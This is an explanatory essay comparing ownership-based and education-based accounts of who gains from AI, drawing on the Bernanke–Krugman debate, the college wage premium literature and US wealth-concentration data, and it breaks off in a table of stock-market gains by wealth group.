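# Who gains from AI: the wealthy or the credentialed?

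## What are the two accounts of who gains from AI?

Economists, politicians and executives disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the distribution of income and wealth, and most of them start from one of two accounts. In the ownership account, the main division is between a small group that holds most assets (shares, businesses, property) and everyone else. AI then mainly benefits the people who own the software companies, the chips and the data centres. In the education account, the main division is between graduates (people with at least a four-year college degree) and workers without a degree, and AI's effect depends on whether it makes the degree worth more or less. Both accounts are older than the technology. They came into conflict in Washington in February 2006, and the present argument about AI repeats much of that exchange. Nearly all the figures on either side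 describe the United States.

### The 2006 exchange

On 15 February 2006, Ben Bernanke testified to Congress for the first time as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Barney Frank, a Democratic congressman, asked whether he shared his predecessor's worry about rising inequality, and Bernanke said he did. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he said "the most important factor" was the rising return to education, a trend of a quarter of a century or more. (The term for this return in the transcript is "school premium", but in a newspaper report, The Spokesman-Review's *New voice, same message*, it is "skill premium", which is almost certainly what he said.) Since about 1980, he said, people with a high school education or less had seen essentially no growth in real wages, while people with a college degree had seen a significant increase. He recommended more education and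 job training.

Two members of the committee objected. Frank accepted that the skill premium had grown but argued that tax policy, budget cuts and attacks on unions had made inequality worse. Carolyn Maloney of New York asked about labour's share of national income, which had fallen unusually low, and said highly skilled constituents were telling her they could not find jobs. Bernanke expected real wages to catch up with productivity, as they had in the late 1990s. He saw "only one fundamental solution" for the distribution of income, which was to raise skills.

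The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Inequality in the United States* also treats comparing wages by education as perhaps the most revealing way to break down the data.

Paul Krugman, an economist who then wrote a column for The New York Times, answered twelve days later in *Graduates Versus Oligarchs* (2006). He called Bernanke's view the "80-20 fallacy", the belief that the fifth or so of workers whose skills suit new technology and globalisation are pulling away from the other four fifths. If that were true, gains should have been large across the whole top fifth. Krugman took his evidence from *Where Did the Productivity Growth Go?*, by Ian Dew-Becker and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University. Between 1972 and 2001, wage and salary income at the 90th percentile (the level that one American in ten exceeds) rose 34 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year. It rose 87 per cent at the 99th percentile,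 181 per cent at the 99.9th and 497 per cent at the 99.99th. Graduates' real earnings fell by more than 5 per cent between 2000 and 2004.

Krugman also thought the education story was so popular because it is comforting. If supply and demand set the return to skill, nobody is to blame, and the cure is better schooling, which almost every politician supports. In his view, "power relations" might explain as much of the growth in inequality as markets did.

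A year later Bernanke made his case at length in a speech, *The Level and Distribution of Economic Well-Being* (2007). He relied mainly on "skill-biased technical change", the hypothesis that new technology raises the productivity of skilled workers more than that of others, so their pay rises faster. He thought the return to education and skill was probably the largest single source of the long rise in inequality, but conceded that the hypothesis has trouble explaining the especially large gains at the very top. Some of his own figures support Krugman. Between 1979 and 2004, the top fifth of households raised its share of after-tax income from 42 to 50 per cent, and roughly six of those eight points went to the top 1 per cent, whose share rose from 8 to 14 per cent.

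Bernanke and Krugman disagreed partly about which comparison to make. Bernanke compared the typical graduate with the typical high school leaver, while Krugman compared a few thousand very high earners with everyone else. Both gaps can grow at once. Given what came later, it is odd that the "oligarchs" in Krugman's 2006 column were largely employees. The percentile figures cover wages and salaries, and Dew-Becker and Gordon traced the gains at the top to entertainment and sports stars and to the pay of chief executives. Income from ownership played little part in the argument.

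### The dispute returns with AI

Krugman shifted his focus to ownership in *Robots and robber barons* (2012). Profits were at a record high and wages were falling as a share of national income, while the pay gap between workers with and without a college education had barely changed since the early 1990s. He suggested that technology might be displacing workers of almost every kind, or that monopoly power might be letting firms raise prices without passing the gains to their staff, but he did not choose between the two explanations. In *Sympathy for the Luddites* (2013), he dated the change to about 2000. Until then the divide had been among workers, but afterwards labour's share of income fell, and the International Labour Organization reported the same in many other countries. On this reading, the catch-up that Bernanke had promised Maloney had not happened.

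In *The New Inequality* (May 2026), Krugman tied the argument to AI. He grants that the education story is partly true, but mainly for the rise in inequality between about 1980 and 2000. Since then, he argues, the main story has been oligarchy, with a growing share of the economy's rewards going to a small group that lives overwhelmingly off its assets. In his account, income is shifting from wages to profits, which raises the capital share (the fraction of national income that goes to owners of assets), and ownership of those assets is becoming more concentrated.

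A hypothetical example shows how capital's share of national income and the concentration of capital income work together. Suppose the richest 1 per cent receive 40 per cent of all capital income and 10 per cent of all wages, and that the capital share is 35 per cent. They then receive 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 10, or 20.5 per cent, of national income. If the capital share rises to 40 per cent, they receive 22 per cent. If their part of capital income also grows to 50 per cent, they receive 26 per cent. Had they received only 10 per cent of capital income, the same as their part of wages, the shift from labour to capital would not have changed their share of national income. Krugman makes the same point in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026). He calls a model with just workers and capitalists "much too simplistic" because inequality among owners makes a falling labour share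 more harmful.

His own view changed during the year. In June, in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, he described himself as somewhat less pessimistic about how labour would fare against capital, or at least more sceptical of the extreme scenarios, and more worried about AI's effect on the reward for traditionally valuable skills, a concern from the education side. By October he expected AI to speed the fall in labour's share even if software takes no one's job, because data centres absorb vast amounts of capital and employ very few people. Money spent on them is not spent on houses or factories, which would have needed more workers, so the demand for labour drops and wages grow more slowly.

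The ownership account also has adherents on Wall Street. Larry Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, warned in his 2026 letter to investors that wealth had flowed mainly to asset owners and that AI could accelerate the trend. Bove (2026), reporting on the letter for Fortune, contrasted his warning with the more familiar fear of white-collar job losses. Fink proposes getting more people to invest. That would benefit BlackRock, which earns its fees from investors, but this is no reason to reject his account of who gains.

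The education account has changed more, because it is now unclear whether technology favours the more educated. Bernanke thought it did. Munis (2026), in *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs*, reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, expects AI to weaken graduates with general humanities training and strengthen people with vocational training. Karp has an interest in this forecast, since he sells AI systems and has long campaigned against conventional degrees. His forecast is still a version of the education account, because it separates winners from losers by the kind of schooling they had. Data on who uses AI do not settle whether Bernanke or Karp is right. The Federal Reserve found in 2026 that workers with a postgraduate degree were more than four times as likely to use generative AI in their jobs as those with a high school education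 or less. Heavy use could mean that AI makes these workers more valuable, or that it is learning to do their work.

### What the measures capture

Income is what a household receives over a period, usually a year. Wealth, or net worth, is what it owns minus what it owes at one moment. The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* puts median household income in 2024 at $83,730, before tax and excluding non-cash benefits. Wealth is spread far more unevenly. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2019 to 2022* reports that median net worth in 2022 was about $3,500 for the poorest quarter of families and $3.79 million for the richest tenth. The average for the poorest quarter was below zero because some families owed more than they owned. A founder whose shares double in value becomes much wealthier without selling any or receiving extra pay.

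The usual measure of the ownership gap is the top wealth share, the fraction of all household wealth that a top group such as the richest 1 per cent holds. For the education gap it is the college wage premium, the difference in pay between college graduates and people with only a high school diploma. Bernanke reported that graduates' median weekly earnings were 38 per cent higher in 1979 and 75 per cent higher in 2006. Economists often prefer to give the premium in log points, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two wages. According to the study abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. Raising e to those powers converts them back to wage ratios, so graduates went from earning about 87 per cent more to about 78 per cent more. Bernanke's figures and these use different methods,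 so they do not form one continuous series.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole distribution in one number, from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). A Gini of 0.4 for income means that the incomes of two people picked at random differ, on average, by 80 per cent of the mean. The result depends heavily on what counts as income. The Census Bureau (2023) reported that between 2021 and 2022 the American Gini fell 1.2 per cent before tax and rose 3.2 per cent after tax.

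A more serious problem with using the Gini to decide between Bernanke and Krugman is that an 80-20 society and an oligarchy can have the same Gini. If graduates are 20 per cent of a country's population and receive 50 per cent of its income, with no differences inside either group, the Gini is their income share minus their population share, or 0.30. It is also 0.30 in a country where 1 per cent of people receive 31 per cent of the income, again with no differences inside either group.

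A credential is a degree or licence that gives access to jobs, while a skill is the ability that the credential should certify. Karp's example of skill without an elite credential is a former police officer who attended a junior college and now manages Maven, the US Army's AI system for processing drone imagery. AI can also change how well people perform without changing their credentials. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes an experiment by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, who gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem and let a random selection of them use AI. More educated people did substantially better than less educated people without AI, but the gap was about three-quarters smaller among those with it. Whether pay would follow performance depends on how much employers pay for skill rather than credentials.

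### Four people, two dividing lines

Degrees and assets often go together. Graduates held 75.5 per cent of American wealth in September 2025, according to The Independent. But a person can have one without the other.

| | Large assets | Few or no assets |
|---|---|---|
| **Degree** | A technology founder | A new graduate with student debt |
| **No degree** | The owner of a chain of car dealerships | A care worker |

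The ownership account compares the columns and the education account compares the rows. Both put the founder ahead and the care worker behind. The new graduate is harder to place because her education groups her with the founder but her assets group her with the care worker, and her loans may put her net worth below his. In 2013 Krugman was already worried about students who borrow heavily to learn skills that are then no longer in demand. The dealership owner has assets but no degree, so he loses nothing if degrees fall in value, and his profits rise if AI trims his office payroll.

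Karp himself belongs in the founder's cell, as a billionaire with a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate in philosophy. He has said that his kind of philosophy training will be hard to market, but his stake in Palantir does not depend on demand for that training.

### What "main imbalance" can mean

People who call one of these divisions the main one may mean that it involves the most money, affects the most people, is growing fastest, or gives its winners the most power. These measures can give different answers. In both imaginary countries above, 30 per cent of all income would have to change hands to make everyone equal, but the number of losers differs. In the graduate-led country, 80 per cent of people fall below the average income, each with about 63 per cent of it. In the oligarchy, 99 per cent fall below the average, each with about 70 per cent of it. More people lose in the oligarchy,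 but each loses less, so even "affects the most people" leaves open whether to measure the number of losers or the size of each loss.

Ranking the gaps by how fast they are growing gives yet another ranking, which depends on the period. In the 1980s the education gap was widening quickly. Since 2022 the college premium has shrunk, while Krugman sees labour's share of income continuing to fall. A large gap can be closing while a newer, smaller one grows quickly.

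Power depends more on how concentrated wealth is than on its total, since a few billionaires can coordinate and spend in ways that tens of millions of moderately prosperous graduates cannot. Krugman stresses this kind of power in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (July 2026). He argues that if AI had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, strongly progressive taxes and robust antitrust policy would probably have contained the damage, but that it arrived when great fortunes already shaped policy on taxes and worker protection. Karp also discusses power, but he divides people by education. He expects AI to reduce the economic power of humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters and increase that of vocationally trained, working-class voters, many of them men.

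## Before AI, did education or the very top drive inequality?

American incomes grew more unequal for decades before AI could have had much effect on them. Some economists attribute this to education, and their model of the college wage premium fits a century of data fairly well. Others emphasize the very top of the income distribution, using simpler evidence, mostly records of who received how much. The two groups rarely measured the same thing, and the best-known comparison of their numbers uses two different kinds of quantity.

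### The race between education and technology

The economist Jan Tinbergen proposed in 1974 that the pay of educated workers depends on a race between technology, which keeps raising employers' demand for them, and schools and colleges, which keep adding to the supply. The extra pay they earn over less educated workers rises when demand grows faster and falls when supply does.

Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, applied the idea to American wages from 1914 to 2017. They assume that graduates and non-graduates can partly replace each other, and that employers pay each group what one more worker of that kind adds to output. Dividing one wage by the other and taking logarithms gives:

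log (graduate wage / non-graduate wage) = (1/σ) × [D − log (graduates / non-graduates)]

The left side is the college wage premium. D is the relative demand for graduates, and the last term is their relative supply. The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. When replacement is easy, σ is high and a wave of new graduates hardly moves the premium, because firms use them in place of non-graduates. When it is hard, the premium falls a lot. Autor and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the relative supply of graduates cuts the premium by about 6 per cent, which puts σ at about 1.62. (They count people with some college but no degree half in each group.)

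From 1979 to 1999, relative demand for graduates grew by 4.21 per cent a year and relative supply by 2.28 per cent. Dividing the difference of 1.93 by 1.62 gives growth in the premium of 1.19 per cent a year. Over twenty years, that adds about 0.24 to the log premium, which was 0.40 in 1979. Graduates went from earning about 49 per cent more than high school leavers to about 89 per cent more.

The same calculation for the whole century, in per cent a year, looks like this:

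| Period | Relative supply of graduates | Relative demand for graduates | College wage premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 2.57 | 1.66 | −0.56 |
| 1939–1959 | 2.63 | 1.80 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.28 | 4.21 | 1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 0.20 |

Demand for graduates grew faster after 1979, but the slowdown in the growth of supply was the larger change. If the supply of graduates had kept growing at 3.51 per cent a year, the premium would have risen by only 0.43 per cent a year, a little over a third of the actual rate. Comparing 1979–2017 with the forty years before, Autor and colleagues attribute 62 per cent of the premium's faster growth to the slowdown in supply.

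*Skills, education, and the rise of earnings inequality* (Autor, 2014) traces part of that slowdown to the Vietnam War. Young men could often defer military service by enrolling in college, so the war raised enrolment. Enrolment dropped when the war ended, and the number of men finishing degrees fell about five years later. The supply of new graduates picked up again only after 2004, and the premium then stopped rising.

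### How far to trust the model

Autor and colleagues calculate the demand column in the table from the formula rather than measuring it. They choose whatever level of demand would reconcile the wages with the supply, so the worked case was bound to give the right answer. For a real test, they replace demand with a smooth trend over time and check whether changes in supply alone can explain the rises and falls in the premium. They mostly can, except in the 1940s, the late 1970s and the early 1980s. For the first two periods, the likely reasons include strong unions and, in the 1970s, a rising minimum wage. The trend also has to bend in 1992, because demand for graduates seems to have slowed just as computers were spreading through offices, which Autor and colleagues call puzzling. Autor has described the premium as the "North Star" of research on wage inequality, and its flattening after 2000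 as unexpected.

The estimate of 1.62 for σ is also uncertain. Studies that find a strong effect of supply on wages are more likely to be published, which biases the published average. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this and for measurement error, and finds a mean σ of 4, with a lower bound of 2. With σ at 4, the supply slowdown would explain about 25 per cent of the premium's faster growth after 1979 instead of 62 per cent, and unobserved demand would explain the rest.

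Britain is an awkward case for the same reason. Blundell, Green and Jin, in *The UK wage premium puzzle* (2016), ask how a large increase in university graduates could have left the graduate wage premium unchanged. Under the formula, demand for graduates must have grown just as fast, but any other result could also have been explained by a different change in demand. Autor cites a survey of twelve European countries that fits the model better. Pay gaps by skill widened in the 1990s except where the supply of graduates had grown a lot.

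Two other criticisms concern what the model leaves out. It treats rising demand for graduates as a smooth trend, which also picks up the effects of anything else that changed gradually, including the decline of unions, whose share of private-sector workers fell from 24 per cent in 1973 to 7 per cent in 2011. Autor and colleagues accept that this could account for some of the trend, though they think technology explains most of it, since individual industries and firms kept hiring more graduates despite their rising wages. The model also deals with relative wages, and Acemoglu and Autor, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2010), point out that it does little to explain why low-skilled men's real wages fell. In its simplest version, a technology that makes graduates more productive should raise everyone's pay, because non-graduates work alongside them. Yet between 1980 and 2012 real hourly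 earnings fell by 11 per cent for men with only a high school diploma and by 22 per cent for men who had not finished high school. Some of the model's problems may come from poor measurement. Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2023), in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, found that allowing for differences in skill between generations helps to explain why the premium moved differently for younger and older workers, which the standard version cannot do.

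The race model is still useful. It probably explains the timing of the premium's rise better than any equally simple model. It is weaker as evidence that technology caused the rise, and it leaves out owners of capital.

### How much of wage inequality comes from education

A rising premium need not account for much of the total rise in inequality. To measure its contribution, Autor and colleagues estimated how much a year of schooling added to hourly pay in 1980, 2000 and 2017. They then calculated how much more unequal the wages of 1980 workers would have been with the 2017 returns to schooling, did the reverse for 2017 workers, and averaged the two results. They measured inequality by the variance of log hourly wages, which is larger when wages are more spread out.

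That variance rose from 0.250 in 1980 to 0.315 in 2000 and 0.374 in 2017, so inequality grew at a similar pace in both periods. Higher returns to education account for 75 per cent of the first increase but only 38 per cent of the second. The drop is smaller on another common measure, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, where education's share falls from 65 to 48 per cent. Other researchers, using different years and methods, have put education's contribution at anywhere from 55 per cent to over 95 per cent, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

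After about 2000, most of the increase in wage inequality occurred among people with similar education, and the largest part was among graduates. Wage inequality among people who had not been to college hardly changed. The return to a year of postgraduate study kept rising, from 0.131 in log terms in 2000 to 0.176 in 2017, while the return to a year of college rose only from 0.126 to 0.141. By 2017, explaining inequality by education meant separating at least people who had not been to college, graduates without postgraduate study, and people with postgraduate study.

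The 75 per cent figure is good evidence that education was the imbalance that affected the most people in the two decades before 2000, because it concerns pay differences across the whole workforce. But it cannot settle the disagreement between Bernanke and Krugman, because the data come from a household survey of wages and salaries. They leave out profits, dividends and capital gains, and such surveys reach very few of the very rich.

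### Autor's $7,107 and $27,951

In his 2014 article, Autor tried to compare the two gaps. The top 1 per cent of American households received 10.0 per cent of household income in 1979 and 22.5 per cent in 2012. He calculated that if their share had returned to 10 per cent and the difference had been divided among the other 99 per cent, each of those households would have received $7,107, or 14 per cent of the median household's income.

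For education, he compared couples in which the husband and wife both worked full time. Couples with two college degrees earned $30,298 more than couples with two high school diplomas in 1979 and $58,249 more in 2012, after inflation. The gap grew by $27,951, about four times the transfer. He concluded that the growth of skill differentials was "arguably even more consequential" for most citizens than the rise of the top 1 per cent. He told MIT News that this mattered to him because he thought talk about the 1 per cent gives young people the message that the game is rigged and college is a waste of money.

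The household gap compares hypothetical couples. It is the sum of the gap between the median male graduate and the median male high school leaver ($34,969 in 2012) and the same gap for women ($23,280). Few real households match either type of couple, since many have one earner, no earners, or partners with different levels of schooling.

A bigger difficulty is that $7,107 is a transfer per household, while $27,951 is a gap between two groups. Closing a gap takes a transfer smaller than the gap itself, because the payer's income falls as the recipient's rises. In an invented population where a third of households are graduate couples and the rest earn what high school couples earn, removing the added $27,951 would take about $18,600 from each graduate couple and give about $9,300 to each other household. That $9,300 is about 30 per cent more than $7,107, whereas the full gap is about four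 times as large.

The answer also depends heavily on the invented figure of one third for graduate couples' share of households. If they were a quarter of households, the others would receive just under $7,000 each, slightly less than they would from the top 1 per cent. If they were a tenth, the others would receive $2,800 each. Only about 30 per cent of the workforce had college degrees at the time, so households with two full-time graduate earners were probably well under a third.

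The top 1 per cent's gains can also be expressed as a gap. Autor's figures imply that their average income rose by roughly $800,000 more than the average income of everyone else. That increase is nearly thirty times the growth in the gap between the two couples.

A third comparison is the total amount of money moved. In a country of 300 households, undoing the rise of the top 1 per cent would move about $2.11 million from three households to the other 297. Undoing the rise in the education gap would move about $1.86 million if 100 of the households were graduate couples. This second total is smaller than the first whatever the proportion of graduate couples, reaching a maximum of about $2.10 million when they are half of all households.

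Autor's own numbers therefore point to the top 1 per cent as the "main imbalance" if that means the most money, though the margin is small in this illustration. They point to education if it means the difference that matters most to an ordinary person deciding what to do at eighteen, because a high school leaver can get a degree but has no practical choice that offers a comparable chance of joining the top 1 per cent.

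The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR, 2014), a Washington think tank co-founded by the economist Dean Baker, criticized the article on other grounds the day it appeared. In Autor's data, men with a college degree who worked full time earned only 3 per cent more in real terms in 2012 than in 1973, although productivity had almost doubled. Women with degrees had gained essentially nothing since 2001. CEPR argued that any line between winners and losers ran between people with advanced degrees and everyone else.

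The choice of 1973 helps this argument, because it was a peak year for male graduates' pay, and Autor's gains start from 1980. But the basic point holds for other start dates. Much of the growth in the education gap came from non-graduates falling behind, so graduates could pull ahead of them without getting a full share of the economy's growth. CEPR's objection is consistent with the gap Autor found, but it weakens the idea that ordinary graduates were the main beneficiaries of the period.

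### Could education explain the very top?

In his 2006 column, Krugman put income at the 99th percentile at about $402,000 a year and at the 99.9th at nearly $1.7 million. He also reported a 497 per cent rise in pay at the 99.99th percentile, which makes the very top the main imbalance in the sense that its pay grew fastest. The figures are weaker evidence of how much money was involved, since a group of one in ten thousand can multiply its pay without taking much from anyone else.

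CEPR used tax data, including capital gains, to track the income shares of the top tenth of Americans from 1978 to 2013. The share of the top 1 per cent rose by 11.13 percentage points, from 8.95 to 20.08 per cent of all income. The next 4 per cent gained 3.46 points, and the 5 per cent below them gained 0.82. The top 1 per cent therefore took nearly three quarters of the top tenth's gain. This is strong evidence that the very top drove inequality by the "most money" test, and it is harder to dispute than the percentile growth rates. But CEPR overreaches in saying it is "all about the 1 percent", because the next 4 per cent also raised their share by about a quarter.

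The top 1 per cent look less dominant in other calculations. NBER's *Inflation Dynamics and the Distribution of Income* (2006), a summary of Dew-Becker and Gordon's study, reports that they received 21.6 per cent of all real income gains between 1966 and 2001. By contrast, Autor's figures for 1979 to 2012 imply that the same group received more than 80 per cent of the growth in average household income. The two calculations cover different years and use different methods, so neither is safe to quote alone.

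*There's more to inequality than education*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, plots the top 1 per cent against workers at each level of education. It finds that the top 1 per cent outpaced graduates by far more than graduates outpaced everyone else. The direction is surely right, but the lines are not comparable, because the one for the top 1 per cent shows after-tax income from all sources and the others show only wages.

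Gregory Mankiw, an economist at Harvard, thought both sides drew the wrong conclusion from such numbers. When Krugman returned to the subject in 2011, Mankiw replied that Krugman was assuming everyone gets the same return from a year of school. If a year always added 10 per cent, a few extra years could never lift anyone from the middle class into the top 1 per cent. Mankiw suggested that education may instead work more like a lottery ticket, so that more schooling raises both average income and the chance of an enormous one. He added that he and Krugman would probably be much less rich if they had stopped after high school.

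Mankiw (2006), in *Inequality and Stochastic Human Capital*, gives a numerical example of how a higher return to education can widen the gap between equally educated people. A poor person has no "human capital" (skills acquired through education) and an income of 1. A middle-class person and a rich person each have ten years of it, but the first earns a return of 5 per cent a year and the second 10 per cent. Their incomes are 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, and 1.10¹⁰, or 2.59. If both returns double, the middle-class income rises by 59 per cent to 2.59, and the rich one by 139 per cent to 6.19. Only the return to education has changed, but an economist who looked only at years of schooling might conclude that education had nothing to do with the wider gap, because the two people have the same amount of it.

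The example depends on returns doubling for everyone, as Mankiw says. If each return had risen by five percentage points instead, the middle-class person would still have gained 59 per cent but the rich one only 56 per cent, and the ratio between them would have stayed almost the same. He gives two reasons why returns might rise proportionally. People with high returns may have more human capital than their years of schooling suggest, for instance because they attended better schools. Or some kinds of education may be riskier than others and respond more strongly when the general return rises, as some shares swing more than the market.

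He also offered to "bet a nickel" that inequality was rising more among educated people than among uneducated ones. Later findings by Autor, Goldin and Katz suggest that he would have won, at least for the years after 2000. But the timing doesn't fit his theory as well, because the return to college rose fastest before 2000, and inequality among graduates should have risen most then too.

His mechanism also does not easily explain the size of the largest incomes. For doubled returns over ten years of education to raise income by 497 per cent, a person would have to start with a return of about 24 per cent a year, and would end up with about 53 times the income of someone with no human capital. *The Wealth Trajectory* (Mankiw, 2008) reports that one American family in 10,000 had an income of more than $10.7 million in 2006. Dividing that by 53 gives an income of about $200,000 for someone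 with no human capital, which is several times too high. Some of the $10.7 million will have come from assets rather than pay, but his mechanism does not explain income from assets either. Mankiw was more cautious in this article than in 2011. He wrote that education was the key to broad trends in inequality, but that it was "less obvious" that it could explain the superrich. He compared degrees to Willy Wonka's chocolate bars, a few of which contain a golden ticket.

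Mankiw's critics asked whose incomes had grown at the top. EPI's *Greg Mankiw Forgets to Offer Data for his Biggest Claim* cites research by Jon Bakija and colleagues showing that executives and finance professionals account for about two thirds of the income growth of the top 1 per cent. Nearly all of them may well have degrees, but if top executives already had degrees in 1979, that does not explain why their pay has multiplied since. Mankiw would have to show that the market value of what they had learned rose enough to explain the increase. The alternative is that they gained more power to set their own pay.

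Baker attributes inequality to policy. In *Thomas Edsall Talks About the Elites Screwing the Masses*, he rejects the idea that automation had sped up and was displacing less educated workers, and blames deliberate government decisions for much of the damage to people without degrees. He also links top incomes to policy. Mankiw's examples of deserving superstars included J.K. Rowling and Steve Jobs, and *Defending the One Percent?* recounts Baker's reply that their incomes depend on copyrights and patents, which governments grant. Since a patent is an asset, this is an argument about ownership, and it bears on who gains from any technology whose value lies in software.

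These figures give the least direct support to Krugman's claim about power, the fourth sense of "main imbalance". He argued that highly unequal societies also tend to be corrupt, and gave the lobbying scandal around Jack Abramoff as an example. Income statistics can show that a small group had the means to buy influence, but not whether it did so. Economists also disagree about why the highest incomes rose. Autor, who did more than most to put education at the centre of the debate, acknowledged in 2014 that the cause might be changing social norms, poor corporate governance or elites' capture of policy, as well as the market.

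## How concentrated is wealth, and how much has AI added?

Most very large fortunes grow in ways that pay records don't capture, so the ownership account has to rest on wealth figures. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1 per cent of American households held 31.7 per cent of all household wealth, or about $55 trillion. That was nearly as much as the bottom 90 per cent held together, according to Bloomberg's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). The top 1 per cent's share reached 32.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the highest since the Federal Reserve's quarterly series began in 1989, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). The share was 22.8 per cent in 1989 and 30.8 per cent in late 2024, according to Voronoi, a data graphics site.

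In mid-2026 the richest 1 per cent of households held about a third of wealth, the next 9 per cent held 36.4 per cent, the next 40 per cent held 28.8 per cent and the bottom half held 2.3 per cent. The "small group that holds most assets" is therefore roughly the richest tenth, about 13.7 million households, who own 69 per cent.

Wealth is also becoming less equal within the top 1 per cent. Osmonbekov (2026) calculates in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the average household in the top 0.1 per cent has about $204 million, 7.7 times as much as the average household in the rest of the top 1 per cent. The ratio was 6.2 at the end of 2019. The bottom half's share of wealth depends heavily on house prices. It peaked at 4.1 per cent in 1992, fell below 1 per cent after the housing crash and has only partly recovered. Ensign and Lahart (2026) report in *The Gap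 Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* that the bottom half's wealth has grown faster in percentage terms since 2019 than any other group's. Growth from such a low base adds few dollars. The bottom half's entire wealth is about $4 trillion, less than a third of the $14.5 trillion that the top 0.1 per cent gained over the same period.

*What the world learned from the American century* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports wealth estimates by the bank UBS for 56 markets. Americans rank second in average wealth per adult, at $696,277, but 28th in median wealth, at $68,998. The American Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.77, the sixth highest.

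### Why estimates of top wealth differ

American tax returns do not record total wealth, so economists have to estimate it. One way is to survey a sample of families, as the Fed does every three years in its Survey of Consumer Finances. But Krugman (2025) points out that a survey of 10,000 people might reach only one member of the richest 0.01 per cent. The Fed therefore uses tax records to find extra wealthy families. Its survey leaves out the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans, and researchers often add those fortunes to the results. The compilers of rich lists multiply known shareholdings by the share price and make rougher guesses about private companies, property and debts. Some claims concern groups too small for any survey. For example, New Savanna's *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026) quotes a New York Times article in which the economist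 Gabriel Zucman estimates that 19 households gained $1.8 trillion in two years.

In a 2016 study, Zucman and Emmanuel Saez estimated wealth by working backwards from income tax returns. If a type of asset yields 4 per cent a year on average, a taxpayer who receives $1 million from it should own about $25 million of it. Economists call this capitalising the income. The method overestimates the wealth of rich people who earn more than the average return. If the average interest rate falls to 1 per cent, $1 million of interest implies a fortune of $100 million, but someone who still earns 4 per cent on corporate bonds has only $25 million.

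Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick revised the estimates by allowing returns to differ between taxpayers. The Federal Reserve's *Wealth concentration levels and growth* (2020) compares their results with the others. The richest 1 per cent's share of wealth, in per cent, was as follows:

| Estimate | 1989 | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman | 27.2 | 35.7 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
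| Smith, Zidar and Zwick | 24.5 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Federal Reserve accounts | 23.9 | 29.9 | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Between 2007 and 2009, when share prices and interest rates collapsed, the top share fell by more than two points in two of the series but rose by more than two points in Saez and Zucman's. Their figures imply that the richest 0.01 per cent kept 42 per cent of their wealth in assets that pay interest. That share is 18 per cent in the Fed's survey, and 10 and 3 per cent in studies of Norway and Sweden. The lower estimates of the top share are therefore more believable, and Saez and Zucman have since reduced theirs. All three series show wealth becoming more concentrated, but the top share rose by about 6 points between 1989 and 2012 in two of them and by more than 13 in Saez and Zucman's.

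Saez and Zucman are also in a dispute about income. With Thomas Piketty, they found that the top 1 per cent's share of national income had risen steeply since 1980. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, two government tax economists, found a much smaller rise before tax and almost none after taxes and benefits. The two sides disagree partly about who receives the income that people hide from the tax authorities. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign most of it to people who already report high incomes, while Auten and Splinter use audit data to spread it more widely. Neither side counts a rise in share prices as income, so a stock market boom would affect their figures mainly through company profits.

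The Fed's quarterly figures for the AI boom rely on forecasts, which is a serious weakness. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that its staff divide national totals for each type of asset among groups according to the survey. They then forecast how the division has changed in the quarters since the latest survey. The mid-2026 figures still relied on the 2022 survey, so nearly the whole AI boom falls in the forecast period. The Fed also revises its past figures. In 2020 it put the top share for 1989 about a percentage point higher than it does now, so a change of half a point in one quarter means little.

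### Who gained from rising share prices

AI affects these figures mainly through the stock market. Investors who expect large profits from AI bid up the shares of companies that make chips, run data centres or sell software, and people who own those shares gain in proportion to their holdings. CBS News attributes much of the American market's strong performance in 2025 to AI investment. In the second quarter of 2026, household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion. Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* that the value of households' shares, including those they own indirectly, rose by $10.7 trillion that quarter.

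The richest 1 per cent held $32.9 trillion in shares and mutual funds in mid-2026, according to Osmonbekov's figures. The next 9 per cent had $24.0 trillion, up from $12.6 trillion at the end of 2022, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th* (2026), a table on the St. Louis Fed's data site. The next 40 per cent's share of all such wealth fell from 12.4 per cent at the end of 2022 to 11.6 per cent in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). We can use these numbers to estimate how the gain was split if we assume that the next 9 per cent held 37 per cent in 2022, as they did in 2026, and that the bottom half held about 1 per cent throughout.

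| Households by wealth | End of 2022, $ trillion | Mid-2026, $ trillion | Gain, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 16.9 | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| Next 9% | 12.6 | 24.0 | 11.4 |
| Next 40% | 4.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
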